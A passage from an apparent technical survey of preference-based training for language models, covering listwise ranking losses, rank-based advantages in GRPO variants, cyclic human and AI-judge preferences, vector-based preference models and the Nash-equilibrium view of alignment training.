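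Only one of the tests used human rankings. Its training data came from the OpenAssistant dataset and had 2,600 prompts with three ranked responses each. LiPO-λ had a win rate of 27.1%, pairwise DPO 25.5% and ranking DPO 23.5%. With 155 test prompts, LiPO-λ's lead over pairwise DPO is two and a half prompts, counting a tie as half a win.

Liu and colleagues also call the Plackett–Luce method "PRO" and present the two as equivalent, but their proof covers only the likelihood. The version they tested uses DPO's scores instead of PRO's per-token averages. In describing the training, they mention neither PRO's temperatures nor its supervised loss, and removing both did the most harm in Song and colleagues' ablation. The temperatures depend on reward gaps, so the complaint that PRO ignores label values does not apply to the complete method. The experiment compares LiPO-λ with ranking DPO and does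 not show how it compares with PRO.

### When the ranking is wrong

The preference model that ranked LiPO's responses agreed with people on only 73% of held-out summary pairs and 70% of dialogue pairs. Many of the rankings must therefore have contained errors, and a longer list gives a labeller more close calls to get wrong. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, changed the Plackett–Luce loss to allow for this:

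$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}}(\text{observed ranking}) + \rho\,\max_{\sigma}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}}(\sigma)$$

The maximum runs over all possible rankings $\sigma$ of the list. Eight responses have 40,320 rankings, but searching through them is unnecessary, because Wu and colleagues prove that ranking the responses from lowest to highest current score gives the highest loss. For scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the observed order A, B, C, the ordinary loss is 0.72 and the loss of the reversed order is 3.72. With $\rho = 0.05$, the robust loss is 0.95 × 0.72 + 0.05 × 3.72 = 0.87.

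The extra term penalises confidence. With two responses and $\rho = 0.05$, the loss is lowest when the policy's scores imply a win rate of 95% for the preferred response, and it rises beyond that. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the implied win rate approaches 100%, even if the label is wrong.

To test the loss, Wu and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per prompt, and damaged some of the training rankings on purpose. They then measured the rank correlation between the policy's scores and clean rankings. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model:

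| Damage to the training rankings | Pairwise DPO | Ranking DPO | Robust, $\rho = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in every ranking | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| A worse response moved to the top in 40% of rankings | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| A worse response moved to the top in every ranking | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

The robust term made a clear difference only in the last row, where every training ranking has the wrong winner. No real dataset should be that bad. Doubling $\rho$ to 0.10 made the term hurt performance instead of improving it, with a correlation of 0.076, so $\rho$ needs tuning.

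Ranking DPO beat pairwise DPO throughout this table, but the pairwise version trained only on comparisons between a chosen and a rejected response, not on all six pairs in each list. Its lower scores may be due more to the missing pairs than to the loss function. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model and clean labels, pairwise DPO scored slightly higher, 0.298 to 0.288. *ADPO* (2025) reports that listwise training finished highest in 11 of 12 noise scenarios, but all of them were synthetic, so this result also calls for caution.

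### Ranking the comparisons themselves

LiPO-λ needs a quality score for each response, which people who compare responses rarely provide. But they do leave clues about how strongly they prefer one response to another. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses these clues to rank the comparisons themselves from strongest preference to weakest, then trains a reward model on that ranking.

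The method uses Plackett–Luce to rank comparisons instead of responses. Each comparison's score is its winner's reward minus its loser's. A dummy item with a score of 0 is always ranked last, so training pushes each winner's reward above its loser's. Suppose the reward gaps are 2 for a comparison that labellers found easy and 0.5 for one they found hard. The exponentials of the three scores are 7.39, 1.65 and 1, so the probability of the correct order (easy, hard, dummy) is 7.39/10.04 × 1.65/2.65 = 0.46. With a single comparison and the dummy item, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, so comparisons without a strength signal can go into the same training run.

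Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues tried three clues on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses:

- Agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. The method matched Bradley–Terry's final result with about 30% fewer pairs.
- Annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
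- Response time did not help, even when the team compared each annotator's times only with one another. Annotators had also written justifications and rated several qualities, which probably blurred the timings.

The gain from agreement is solid, with 30 training runs per method, but it relies on four judgements of every pair. Only a team that already collects several labels per pair can get it without extra labelling. The language experiments trained a reward model but did not use it to train a policy.

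### Ranks in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has also adopted rankings, though for a different purpose. A popular alternative to PPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of responses to each prompt and does without a value network. It compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group, and the resulting advantage determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the response's probability:

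$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) replace the size of the reward with its rank. They argue that a reward model is more reliable at identifying which response is better than how much better it is, because it learns from comparisons. The best of $G$ responses gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced in between.

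| Reward | GRPO advantage | GOPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| 1.0 | −0.43 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | −0.54 | −0.67 |
| 0.7 | −0.75 | −2.00 |

In this example, the outlying reward of 3.0 raises the group's mean, so GRPO makes the second-best response less probable, while GOPO makes it more probable. If the reward of 3.0 is a reward model error, GOPO limits its effect on the other responses but still makes the overrated response more probable.

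Choi and colleagues trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with groups of eight responses and used GPT-5 to compare the results. At the end of training, GOPO's win rate against GRPO ranged from 49% to 59% across models, tasks and sampling temperatures. GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

Part of this speed may come from the scale of the advantages. For a group of eight, GOPO's advantages have a mean square of 1.71, while GRPO's have a mean square of 1. The KL penalty therefore has less relative effect in GOPO, and Choi and colleagues show that GOPO moves away from the reference policy faster. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence would separate the benefit of ranks from the benefit of a weaker penalty.

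Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in an independent test, reported in *G3PO*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and changed only the formula for the advantage. With rewards from a learned model that scores reasoning steps, GOPO averaged 37.1% on seven benchmarks and GRPO 36.4%. With rewards for correct final answers, GOPO averaged 36.0% and GRPO 37.4%. Each figure comes from a single run. The second result makes sense because final answers are either right or wrong, so most responses in a group tie, but GOPO must still put the tied responses in some order.

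Ranks can also mislead when the whole group is good. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) points out that a valid solution may receive a negative advantage because the others in its group are better. Pronesti and colleagues partly address this by ranking on correctness first and using the learned scores only to order responses with the same outcome. A correct answer then always ranks above a wrong one, but if all eight responses are correct, the lower half still receives negative advantages. This method averaged 42.1%, against 39.5% for the best weighted sum of the two rewards.

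Sampling a group requires starting the same task several times, which is impractical for an agent working on a live system. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) instead ranks stored attempts from different moments in training. The method repeatedly draws a few attempts, keeps the best and trains on those. It matched GRPO and PPO on a puzzle game and a search task.

All these methods produce the ranking by sorting scores the training system already has. Sorting removes unreliable information and adds none, so its success is little evidence about whether people should rank responses or compare pairs.

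### Longer lists

In LiPO's experiments, most methods improved when the lists grew beyond two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving up to eight. Compared with a list of two, a list of eight needs 28 judgements from the preference model instead of one, and gives the policy four times as many responses per prompt to train on. The experiment therefore does not show what the ranking itself contributed beyond the extra data.

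Wu and colleagues varied the length in a setting where the current policy wrote the responses and a reward model ranked them. For the 8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 compared the trained policy's answers with the dataset's preferred ones:

| Responses per prompt | Ordinary loss | Robust loss, $\rho = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0% | 27.7% |
| 4 | 23.8% | 28.9% |

Using four responses gave slightly worse results than using two under the ordinary loss, and slightly better results under the robust loss. Wu and colleagues conclude that robustness makes longer lists useful, but most of the improvement was already present with two responses.

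In the simulated-robot experiments, Katkuri and colleagues used four queries per round and varied the number of images in each. Plackett–Luce rankings of three, four and five images led to success rates of 74%, 86% and 81% at opening a drawer, and single pairs led to 89%. At closing a door, the rankings led to 40%, 48% and 54%, and pairs led to 39%. The differences are mostly noise, but a query that covers ten pairs was far less than ten times as useful as a query that covers one. Using only one three-image ranking per round lowered the success rate on the drawer to 49%.

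Sampling more responses can help even if training uses only two of them, because the best pair in a larger pool is better. *DCRM* (2025) tested this by choosing one training pair from either five or eight responses. Choosing from five raised a benchmark score from 12.6 to 22.4, and choosing from eight raised it to 23.4. All the responses came from one model, which limits how different they can be.

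### What a ranking costs to label

Whether a ranking saves labour depends on what takes the annotator's time. Under Plackett–Luce, one ranking of $K$ equally good responses carries as much information about their scores as $2(K-H_K)$ separate comparisons, with $H_K$ as defined earlier. That is 3.8 comparisons for four responses and 12.3 for nine. (This is more than the four independent comparisons mentioned earlier, because overlapping pairs also carry information.)

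Ranking nine responses saves time if annotators spend most of their time reading, because they read nine responses instead of about 25, and one prompt instead of 12. The saving disappears if they spend most of their time comparing responses, because sorting nine items can require 19 comparisons even with the best possible procedure, more than the 12 that the ranking replaces.

Measured times suggest that reading takes up much of the annotation time for long responses. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a difficult query. Marking the good and bad passages as well took only 9% longer. Annotation time and cost vary widely with the material. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair, at $0.10 to $0.70 each. Neither study timed full rankings. The missing experiment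 would give annotators equal hours for rankings and for pairs, then compare the language models trained on each.

*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, written in 2022 and released in 2026) is the closest study of the labelling task itself. Ou and colleagues gave each of 360 people one of six interfaces for judging text summaries and colour-corrected photographs, including rating scales, a choice between two options and several kinds of ranking. They recommend a ranking that lets people show how far apart the items are and leave ties. Such an interface would supply the label values that LiPO-λ needs.

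Teams that keep to pairs can still use their annotation budget better by choosing which pairs to label. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) compares ways to do this. With a small budget, its Swiss InfoGain method gave more varied and higher-quality annotations. With a nearly unlimited one, a method based on voting rules produced better rankings than random pairs did.

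## Cyclic preferences and models that compare two responses directly

Every training method in the last two sections gives each response a single score, from either a reward model or the policy itself, so none of them can represent a cycle. How much this matters depends on how often people's preferences really form cycles, and on whether a model that compares two responses directly predicts their choices better.

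### A population whose preferences form a cycle

Suppose three groups of people rank the same three responses:

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

The first and third groups put A above B, so A beats B 65% of the time. The first and second groups put B above C, so B beats C 75% of the time. The second and third groups put C above A, so C beats A 60% of the time. Each person ranks the three responses consistently, and the cycle appears only in the majorities. As with the three equal groups in the Plackett–Luce example, no set of scores can match all three majorities.

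A reward model trained on this population's preferences still gives each response a score. If the three pairs occur equally often in the data, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives B a score of 0.34, A 0.27 and C 0. B ranks first because it has the highest average win rate against the other two responses, at 55%, versus 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C.

| Comparison | Actual win rate | Bradley–Terry prediction |
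|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 48% |
| B over C | 75% | 58% |
| C over A | 60% | 43% |

The fit gets two of the three majorities wrong. The order A, B, C would get only one wrong, but the model is fitted to win rates, not to the number of correct majorities. Reinforcement learning then amplifies B's small lead. If the reference policy gives each response the same probability and $\beta$ is 0.02, the value Ouyang and colleagues used, the optimal KL-penalised policy produces B 97% of the time, even though 65% of people prefer A to B.

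The reward model's choice also depends on which pairs the labellers happened to compare. Changing the mix of pairs, without changing anyone's opinion, can put any of the three responses first:

| Share of A–B, B–C and C–A pairs | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 45%, 10%, 45% | 0.29 | 0 | 0.39 |

A's win over B counts for more in the second row, and C's heavy defeat by B hardly counts in the third. For this population, Nash learning would produce a policy that sometimes gives each of the three responses.

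### When a score is enough

Liu and colleagues prove that, if no two responses tie, a score can represent majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Here, a score represents the preferences if the response the majority prefers in each pair has the higher score, whatever the size of the gap.

Scores put the responses in order, so they cannot represent a cycle. Conversely, if there are no cycles and no ties, the majorities put all the responses in a single order, and any scores that decrease along this order match the majorities. The theorem therefore applies to every kind of reward model, not only Bradley–Terry.

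Checking groups of three responses is enough to detect cycles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Liu and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that any longer cycle also contains a cycle of three.

Bradley–Terry requires more than the absence of a cycle. The win rates must also be consistent with each other, as in the earlier example of coffee, tea and water. Pukdee and colleagues give the exact condition, which is that each response can be assigned a positive number so that the odds of one response beating another equal the ratio of their numbers. When this condition holds, multiplying the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A gives 1. The population above fails the condition because the product is 1.86 × 3 × 1.5 = 8.4.

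Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way to collect data that guarantees a Bradley–Terry fit, which is to draw each prompt's winning response from one distribution and, independently, its losing response from another. They warn that the Bradley–Terry model may fit badly when someone creates the winner by editing the loser, because the two responses are then not independent.

### How likely is a cycle?

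Cycles are uncommon with three responses. When Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings at random, about 6% of the resulting populations had a cycle.

Cycles become much more likely as the number of responses grows. Suppose at least three labellers each rank $n$ responses, and every ranking is equally probable. Liu and colleagues prove that the majorities contain a cycle with probability at least

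$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. A rough calculation shows why the probability approaches 1. Three random rankings of three responses form a cycle with probability 12/216, or 5.6%. A hundred responses contain 33 separate groups of three, each with an independent 5.6% chance, so the probability of at least one cycle is 85% or more. For 300 responses it is at least 99.7%.

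Assuming that every ranking is equally probable is unrealistic, since some responses are plainly better than others. Liu and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which each response has a weight and better responses tend to rank higher. The weights must stay between two fixed limits, and the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of labellers.

The second version is weaker evidence against reward models than it first appears. It uses the Plackett–Luce formula for the probability of a ranking, with each weight equal to the exponential of a score, so the win rates in the wider population follow Bradley–Terry exactly and contain no cycle. The cycles in the theorem arise because a small panel of labellers is a noisy sample of that population. If three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a panel of three labellers produces a cycle 1.1% of the time, and a panel of a hundred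 almost never does. The theorem shows that no score can reproduce all the majority votes of a small panel on many responses, but a reward model meant to represent the wider population does not need to reproduce them.

A cycle that persists however many people vote requires disagreement with more structure, such as the three camps in the population above. Neither version of the theorem describes how common such camps are. Other kinds of disagreement cannot produce a cycle of majorities, such as when responses differ only in length and each person prefers whichever response is closer to their ideal length.

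A cycle may also involve only responses that a good policy would avoid anyway. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, in which each figure is the win rate of the row over the column:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50% | 51% | 46% | 47% |
| **2** | 49% | 50% | 51% | 48% |
| **3** | 54% | 49% | 50% | 49% |
| **4** | 53% | 52% | 51% | 50% |

When responses 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle but response 4 beats all of them, response 4 is the Condorcet winner, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to evenly sampled pairs also ranks it first. A cycle among three bad responses in a set of 300 is nearly harmless. Cycles are more serious when the set has no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium policy must then be mixed, meaning that it randomizes between responses.

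### Measured cycles in people and AI judges

Since at least 1969, psychologists have studied whether one person's preferences can form a cycle, and Munos and colleagues treat the question as unsettled. Researchers cannot answer it with ranking datasets, because an annotator who puts nine responses in order has no way to express a cycle. They have to ask about each pair separately and repeat the questions, since people who are merely unsure can also give cyclic answers. Someone who compares three responses by tossing a coin for each pair produces a cycle 25% of the time.

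Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 example of a group cycle in a large electorate, but there is very little data on such cycles in groups of people judging language model responses. The papers that argue for preference models rely on worked examples, proofs and artificial datasets, and do not report how often these cycles occur.

Measuring this would take a lot of labelling. Most preference datasets have one judgement per pair, which is little evidence of what the majority thinks. Even three judgements are far too few. A panel of three people drawn at random from the 40–35–25 population shows the cycle only 21% of the time, because any two members of the same camp outvote the third. With 100 judges, C's expected 60–40 lead over A is still only two standard errors from an even split.

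In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present examples of cycles from UltraFeedback, whose responses have separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. In one example, three responses, A, B and C, describe an arts centre in Mississippi. They argue that people could prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C because C describes a different institution, and C to A because C is more thorough. But the ratings they print do not form a cycle, so the example shows only how one could arise. C's ratings total 17, A's 14 and B's 13, and C beats each of the others on more criteria than it loses.

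AI judges are much easier to test. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models judge three language models' answers to the same instructions. The judges compared every pair of answers in both orders, and the team averaged the results and counted the instructions on which a judge's preferences were inconsistent.

| Judge | Share of instructions with inconsistent preferences |
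|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, clear gaps between the three models | 4.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, three models of similar quality | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, all four sets of models | 20.9% to 22.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to the 25% that coin tosses would produce. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model could not tell good answers from bad ones and relied on biases instead. One of these, position bias, is a tendency to favour a response because it comes first or second, and it accounts for some but not all of the inconsistency.

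Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 language models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions. This is reassuring for leaderboards but less so for training, because a policy chooses its response to each prompt separately. A cycle on one prompt can therefore matter even if it disappears in the average.

Both of these judges are now several generations old, but newer models are inconsistent too. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to choose between pairs of jokes, cities, isotopes and people in moral dilemmas, varying the wording, the order and the labels of the options. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

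Their statistical test detects a broader problem than cycles. If A beats B 65% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, then under any model that adds random noise to fixed scores, A must beat C at least 75% of the time. A win rate of 60% would violate this rule without creating a cycle. In every combination of model and task, Chawla and colleagues found violations too large to be noise around a single ordering, even after controlling for wording and order. The test does not measure how often cycles occur.

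Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of several orderings to each model's choices, which treats a single language model like the population with three camps. On the moral dilemmas, the fit used the equivalent of 4.9 orderings for DeepSeek-R1 14B and about 2.6 for human answers. In 8 of the 28 combinations, it used only one. The human result is evidence that people disagree in a structured way, but a mixture of orderings does not have to produce a cycle.

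These results affect training because AI judges provide the labels for many preference datasets. A cycle in such a dataset may be the judge's error, and a model flexible enough to represent cycles in human preferences will learn that error too.

### A model with two inputs

A preference model, which predicts the probability that the first of two responses wins, learns from the same comparisons as a reward model. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

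$$-\log \mathcal{P}(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

averaged over the data.

A model that compares two responses directly can fit each pair's probability separately. If 65% of people prefer A to B, the average loss on that pair is lowest when the model predicts exactly 65%, whatever it predicts for B and C. On the 40–35–25 population, an ideal model of this kind has an average loss of 0.628. The best Bradley–Terry model has an average loss of 0.685, barely better than the 0.693 of a model that always predicts 50%.

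The output must also be antisymmetric, which means that the two orders of a pair have to agree on every prompt:

$$\mathcal{P}(y \succ y') + \mathcal{P}(y' \succ y) = 1$$

If swapping two responses changes the preference probability from p to 1 − p, a response ties with an identical copy of itself, and one policy's gain is always the other's loss, as Nash learning requires. A reward model meets this condition automatically because swapping the responses only changes the sign of the difference between their scores. A language model that reads the two responses in sequence is not guaranteed to meet it, because it processes the second response in the context of the first.

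Suppose a preference model gives coffee a 70% chance of beating tea when coffee comes first, but gives tea a 45% chance when tea comes first. The two orders imply win rates of 70% and 55% for coffee. Averaging them gives 62.5% and restores antisymmetry, but requires running the model twice. Shuffling the order of the responses in the training data takes less compute, but according to Zhang and colleagues, the output remains highly asymmetric.

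Two-input models differ mainly in how their input is formatted and how they output a preference. PairRM, from 2023, joins the prompt and the two responses with separator tokens, and a small classifier on the last token predicts the winner. Munos and colleagues prompted a language model to pick the better of two summaries and trained it on the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of one chosen token.

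Any capable language model can therefore serve as a preference model without extra training by following such an instruction. Munos and colleagues suggest starting from a prompted judge and refining it on human comparisons. With current models, the prompted judge may be good enough without this refinement, but its biases will affect its comparisons.

Some of these biases are worse when a judge compares two responses directly. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters as judges. They rewrote the response that a judge had rejected to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge switched its preference in about 35% of cases when it compared the responses directly, and in 9% when it scored them separately on a scale of 1 to 7.

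Part of this gap may come from ties. When two responses met the instructions equally well, separate scoring gave them the same score at least 85% of the time, but direct comparison declared a tie at most 7% of the time. A judge that is forced to choose between two equally good responses will base its choice on an irrelevant difference. So although a preference model can represent more patterns than a reward model, its labels can still be less reliable.

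Comparing pairs also takes more compute. A reward model scores eight responses in eight runs, while a two-input model needs 28 runs to compare every pair, or 56 if it reads each pair in both orders.

### Representing a cycle with vectors

The General Preference Model, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, avoids this cost by reading each response separately, as a reward model does. Instead of one score, it gives each response a vector, a list of numbers. In the simplest version, the vector has two coordinates, and the preference score for $y$ over $y'$ is

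$$s(y \succ y') = v_1 v'_2 - v_2 v'_1$$

where $(v_1, v_2)$ is the vector of $y$ and $(v'_1, v'_2)$ is the vector of $y'$. The logistic function turns this score into a probability. Swapping the responses changes the sign of the score, so the model is antisymmetric by construction and has no position bias.

The following vectors reproduce the 40–35–25 population:

| Response | Vector |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) |
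| B | (−1.07, 0.62) |
| C | (−1.07, −0.41) |

The score for A over B is 1 × 0.62 − 0 × (−1.07) = 0.62, which gives a win rate of 65%. The score for B over C is (−1.07) × (−0.41) − 0.62 × (−1.07) = 1.10, or 75%. The score for C over A is (−1.07) × 0 − (−0.41) × 1 = 0.41, or 60%. A response beats any other whose vector lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. The model can represent this cycle because the anticlockwise turns from A to B, B to C and C back to A are each less than half a turn.

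Bradley–Terry is a special case. If every vector has the form $(r, 1)$, the formula reduces to $r - r'$, the difference between two ordinary scores. All the vectors then lie on a straight line, so the preferences cannot form a cycle.

Longer vectors add more pairs of coordinates, each of which contributes its own term to the score:

$$s(y \succ y') = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \big(v_{2l-1} v'_{2l} - v_{2l} v'_{2l-1}\big)$$

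In matrix notation, this is a product of the two vectors with a skew-symmetric matrix, which changes sign when its rows and columns are swapped. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough coordinates the formula can represent any antisymmetric set of preferences over a finite number of responses. In practice they used two to eight coordinates, although the number of possible responses is practically unlimited.

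Their implementation also fixes the length of each vector at 1 and multiplies each term by a scale that depends on the prompt. This keeps the scores bounded but makes the model less flexible. Under this constraint, the model cannot match the three win rates above exactly with two coordinates, but it can with four.

To test whether the General Preference Model learns cycles, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets from UltraFeedback. They looked for sets of three responses in which, for example, A was more honest than B, B was more helpful than C, and C was more honest than A. They labelled each comparison as a plain preference, without the criterion. On comparisons held out from training, the General Preference Model was right 100% of the time, while Bradley–Terry was right between 50.0% and 62.9% of the time. No reward model could have exceeded 67% on complete cycles of three, because it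 must get at least one of the three comparisons wrong.

This confirms that the model can represent a cycle, which the formula already guarantees. It does not show that people's preferences are cyclic, because the cycles come from changing the question from one pair to the next. The test was also easy, since each dataset had 216 to 363 examples, the models trained on it for 50 epochs, and the held-out pairs came from the same collection as the training data.

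### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Most preferences probably combine a general order of quality with some cycles, and the General Preference Model has to express both with the same vectors. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, show that this is not always possible. Suppose a response D beats A, B and C, the three responses in the cycle. With two coordinates, D would need a direction from which A, B and C all lie less than half a turn anticlockwise. No such direction exists, because the three surround the origin. Four coordinates are enough for this example, but for any fixed number of coordinates there is some cycle for which the model cannot represent a response that beats every member.

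Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary reward to the vector formula:

$$s(y \succ y') = \big(r(y) - r(y')\big) + v^\top W v'$$

The first part ranks the responses, and the second part represents cycles using a skew-symmetric matrix $W$. Because the second part is bounded, a high enough reward for D is sufficient to put it on top.

Huang and colleagues base this on a theorem that any preference score has a unique split into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the 40–35–25 population, the log-odds are 0.62 for A over B, 1.10 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A. Averaging each response's log-odds against all three, counting 0 against itself, gives transitive scores of 0.16 for B, 0.07 for A and −0.23 for C. Subtracting the differences between these scores from the log-odds leaves a cyclic part of 0.71 for each of A over B, B over C and C over A. The cyclic part alone would make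 each of these win rates 67%. It is much larger than the gaps between the transitive scores, which is why Bradley–Terry does so badly on this population.

A trained model separates the general order of quality from the cyclic part less completely. The separation requires the vectors to average zero, but in a model that Huang and colleagues examined they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the cyclic part probably contained some of the general order.

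On artificial data with a cycle and a response that beats all its members, the hybrid model learned faster and more accurately than a General Preference Model with four coordinates. These datasets also came from UltraFeedback ratings. RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2, use ordinary prompts and compare good responses with worse ones. This table gives the accuracies on both, using the best number of coordinates for each model:

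| Benchmark | Size of base model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2 billion | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
| RewardBench | 8 billion | 90.6% | 91.9% | – |
| RewardBench 2 | 2 billion | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 8 billion | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

Zhang and colleagues produced the first two rows and Huang and colleagues the last two, using the same two base models. The small model's large gain on RewardBench nearly disappeared on RewardBench 2, and the larger model gained about a point or less from either method. In one configuration of the 8-billion-parameter hybrid model, removing the fixed vector length raised the average by 0.6 points, so differences of this size could easily come from design details.

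Neither benchmark tests for cycles. Each question has correct and incorrect responses, so a good enough reward model could answer every question correctly. The gains may come from the extra parameters or from the prompt-dependent scale. Huang and colleagues also point to the hybrid model's better result on questions with several equally good answers, but at 8 billion parameters it beat Bradley–Terry by only 74.5% to 73.5%.

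### How the choice of pairs affects each model

The reward model's winner changed with the mix of pairs in the 40–35–25 population because its training loss gives more weight to pairs that occur more often. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training minimises the KL divergence between the actual and predicted win rates of each pair, weighted by that pair's frequency in the data. If scores can match all the win rates, the divergence can be zero for every pair and the weights make no difference. Otherwise, the model cannot fit every pair exactly, and the weights determine which pairs it fits best.

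More data does not remove the error caused by assuming the Bradley–Terry model when it is incorrect. In simulations by Pukdee and colleagues, increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 reduced the average error in predicted win rates from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the model was correct, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when it was not.

An ideal preference model can set each pair's probability independently, so its best prediction for a pair is the share of people who prefer the first response. Munos and colleagues point out that this share does not depend on how the pair was selected for the dataset. Collecting more B–C comparisons makes the estimate more precise but does not change its target of 75%.

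This argument assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent every pair exactly. With 1,000 comparisons in the proportions 45%, 10% and 45%, there are about 450 judgements on A–B and 100 on B–C, so the standard errors are 2.2 and 4.3 percentage points. For a pair that nobody has compared, the model must generalise from similar text. If the network is too small to fit every pair, fitting some pairs better means fitting others worse, and the frequent ones count for more, as with Bradley–Terry.

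A reward model's accuracy depends on how well its training data covers the test prompts. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback prompts. Accuracy was 82.2% after training on UltraFeedback and 74.0% after training on Anthropic's HH-RLHF. A separate reward model supplied the test labels, so they could not contain a cycle, and the gap must have other causes, such as the mismatch between HH-RLHF's emphasis on safety and UltraFeedback's general instructions. A two-input model has the same problem with unfamiliar text.

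The difference matters most when training alternates between improving the policy and collecting new comparisons, because the pairs the policy generates change as it improves. Munos and colleagues argue that a reward model must then be relearned from scratch, whereas a preference model can be updated with the new comparisons. They expect the preference model to be significantly less sensitive to the sampling policy, but do not measure by how much. They still keep the KL penalty, partly because a preference model, like a reward model, may be less accurate on unfamiliar responses.

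## The Nash equilibrium as the target of training

Training with a reward model has an obvious target, the response with the highest score. A preference model predicts how often people prefer one response to another, which does not by itself identify a response to aim for. When preferences form a cycle that includes every good response, each good response loses to another, so the target has to be a policy that randomises. Munos and colleagues define that policy through a game.

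### The preference game

Two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, answer the same prompt, and the preference model compares their responses. Each policy's payoff is its win rate, averaged over the prompts and over the responses that the policies draw:

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\; y' \sim \pi'(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

The two payoffs add to 1, so one policy can gain only what the other loses. In the 40–35–25 population, A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 75% and C beats A 60%, so A beats C 40% of the time. If one policy always gives A and the other gives B and C equally often, the first wins (65% + 40%)/2 = 52.5% of the time.

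Nobody plans to deploy two competing models. The opponent stands for any other policy that training could have produced, and the aim is to find one policy that holds up against the worst of them:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

For each candidate $\pi$, the minimum finds the opponent that beats it most often. The maximum then selects the candidate whose worst result is best. These are the worst results of five candidates in the 40–35–25 population:

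| Candidate policy | Most damaging opponent | Candidate's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | Always C | 40% |
| Always B | Always A | 35% |
| Always C | Always B | 25% |
| One third each | Always B | 46.7% |
| A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | None stands out | 50% |

An opponent can beat a policy that always gives the same response by choosing a response that is preferred to that one. If the policy instead randomises over all three responses in the right proportions, no opponent wins more than half the time.

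### Why a solution exists and why its value is one half

No policy is guaranteed to win more than half the time, because its opponent could be an identical policy, and two identical policies each win half the time. For the same reason, a policy chosen after its opponent's probabilities are known can always win at least half the time.

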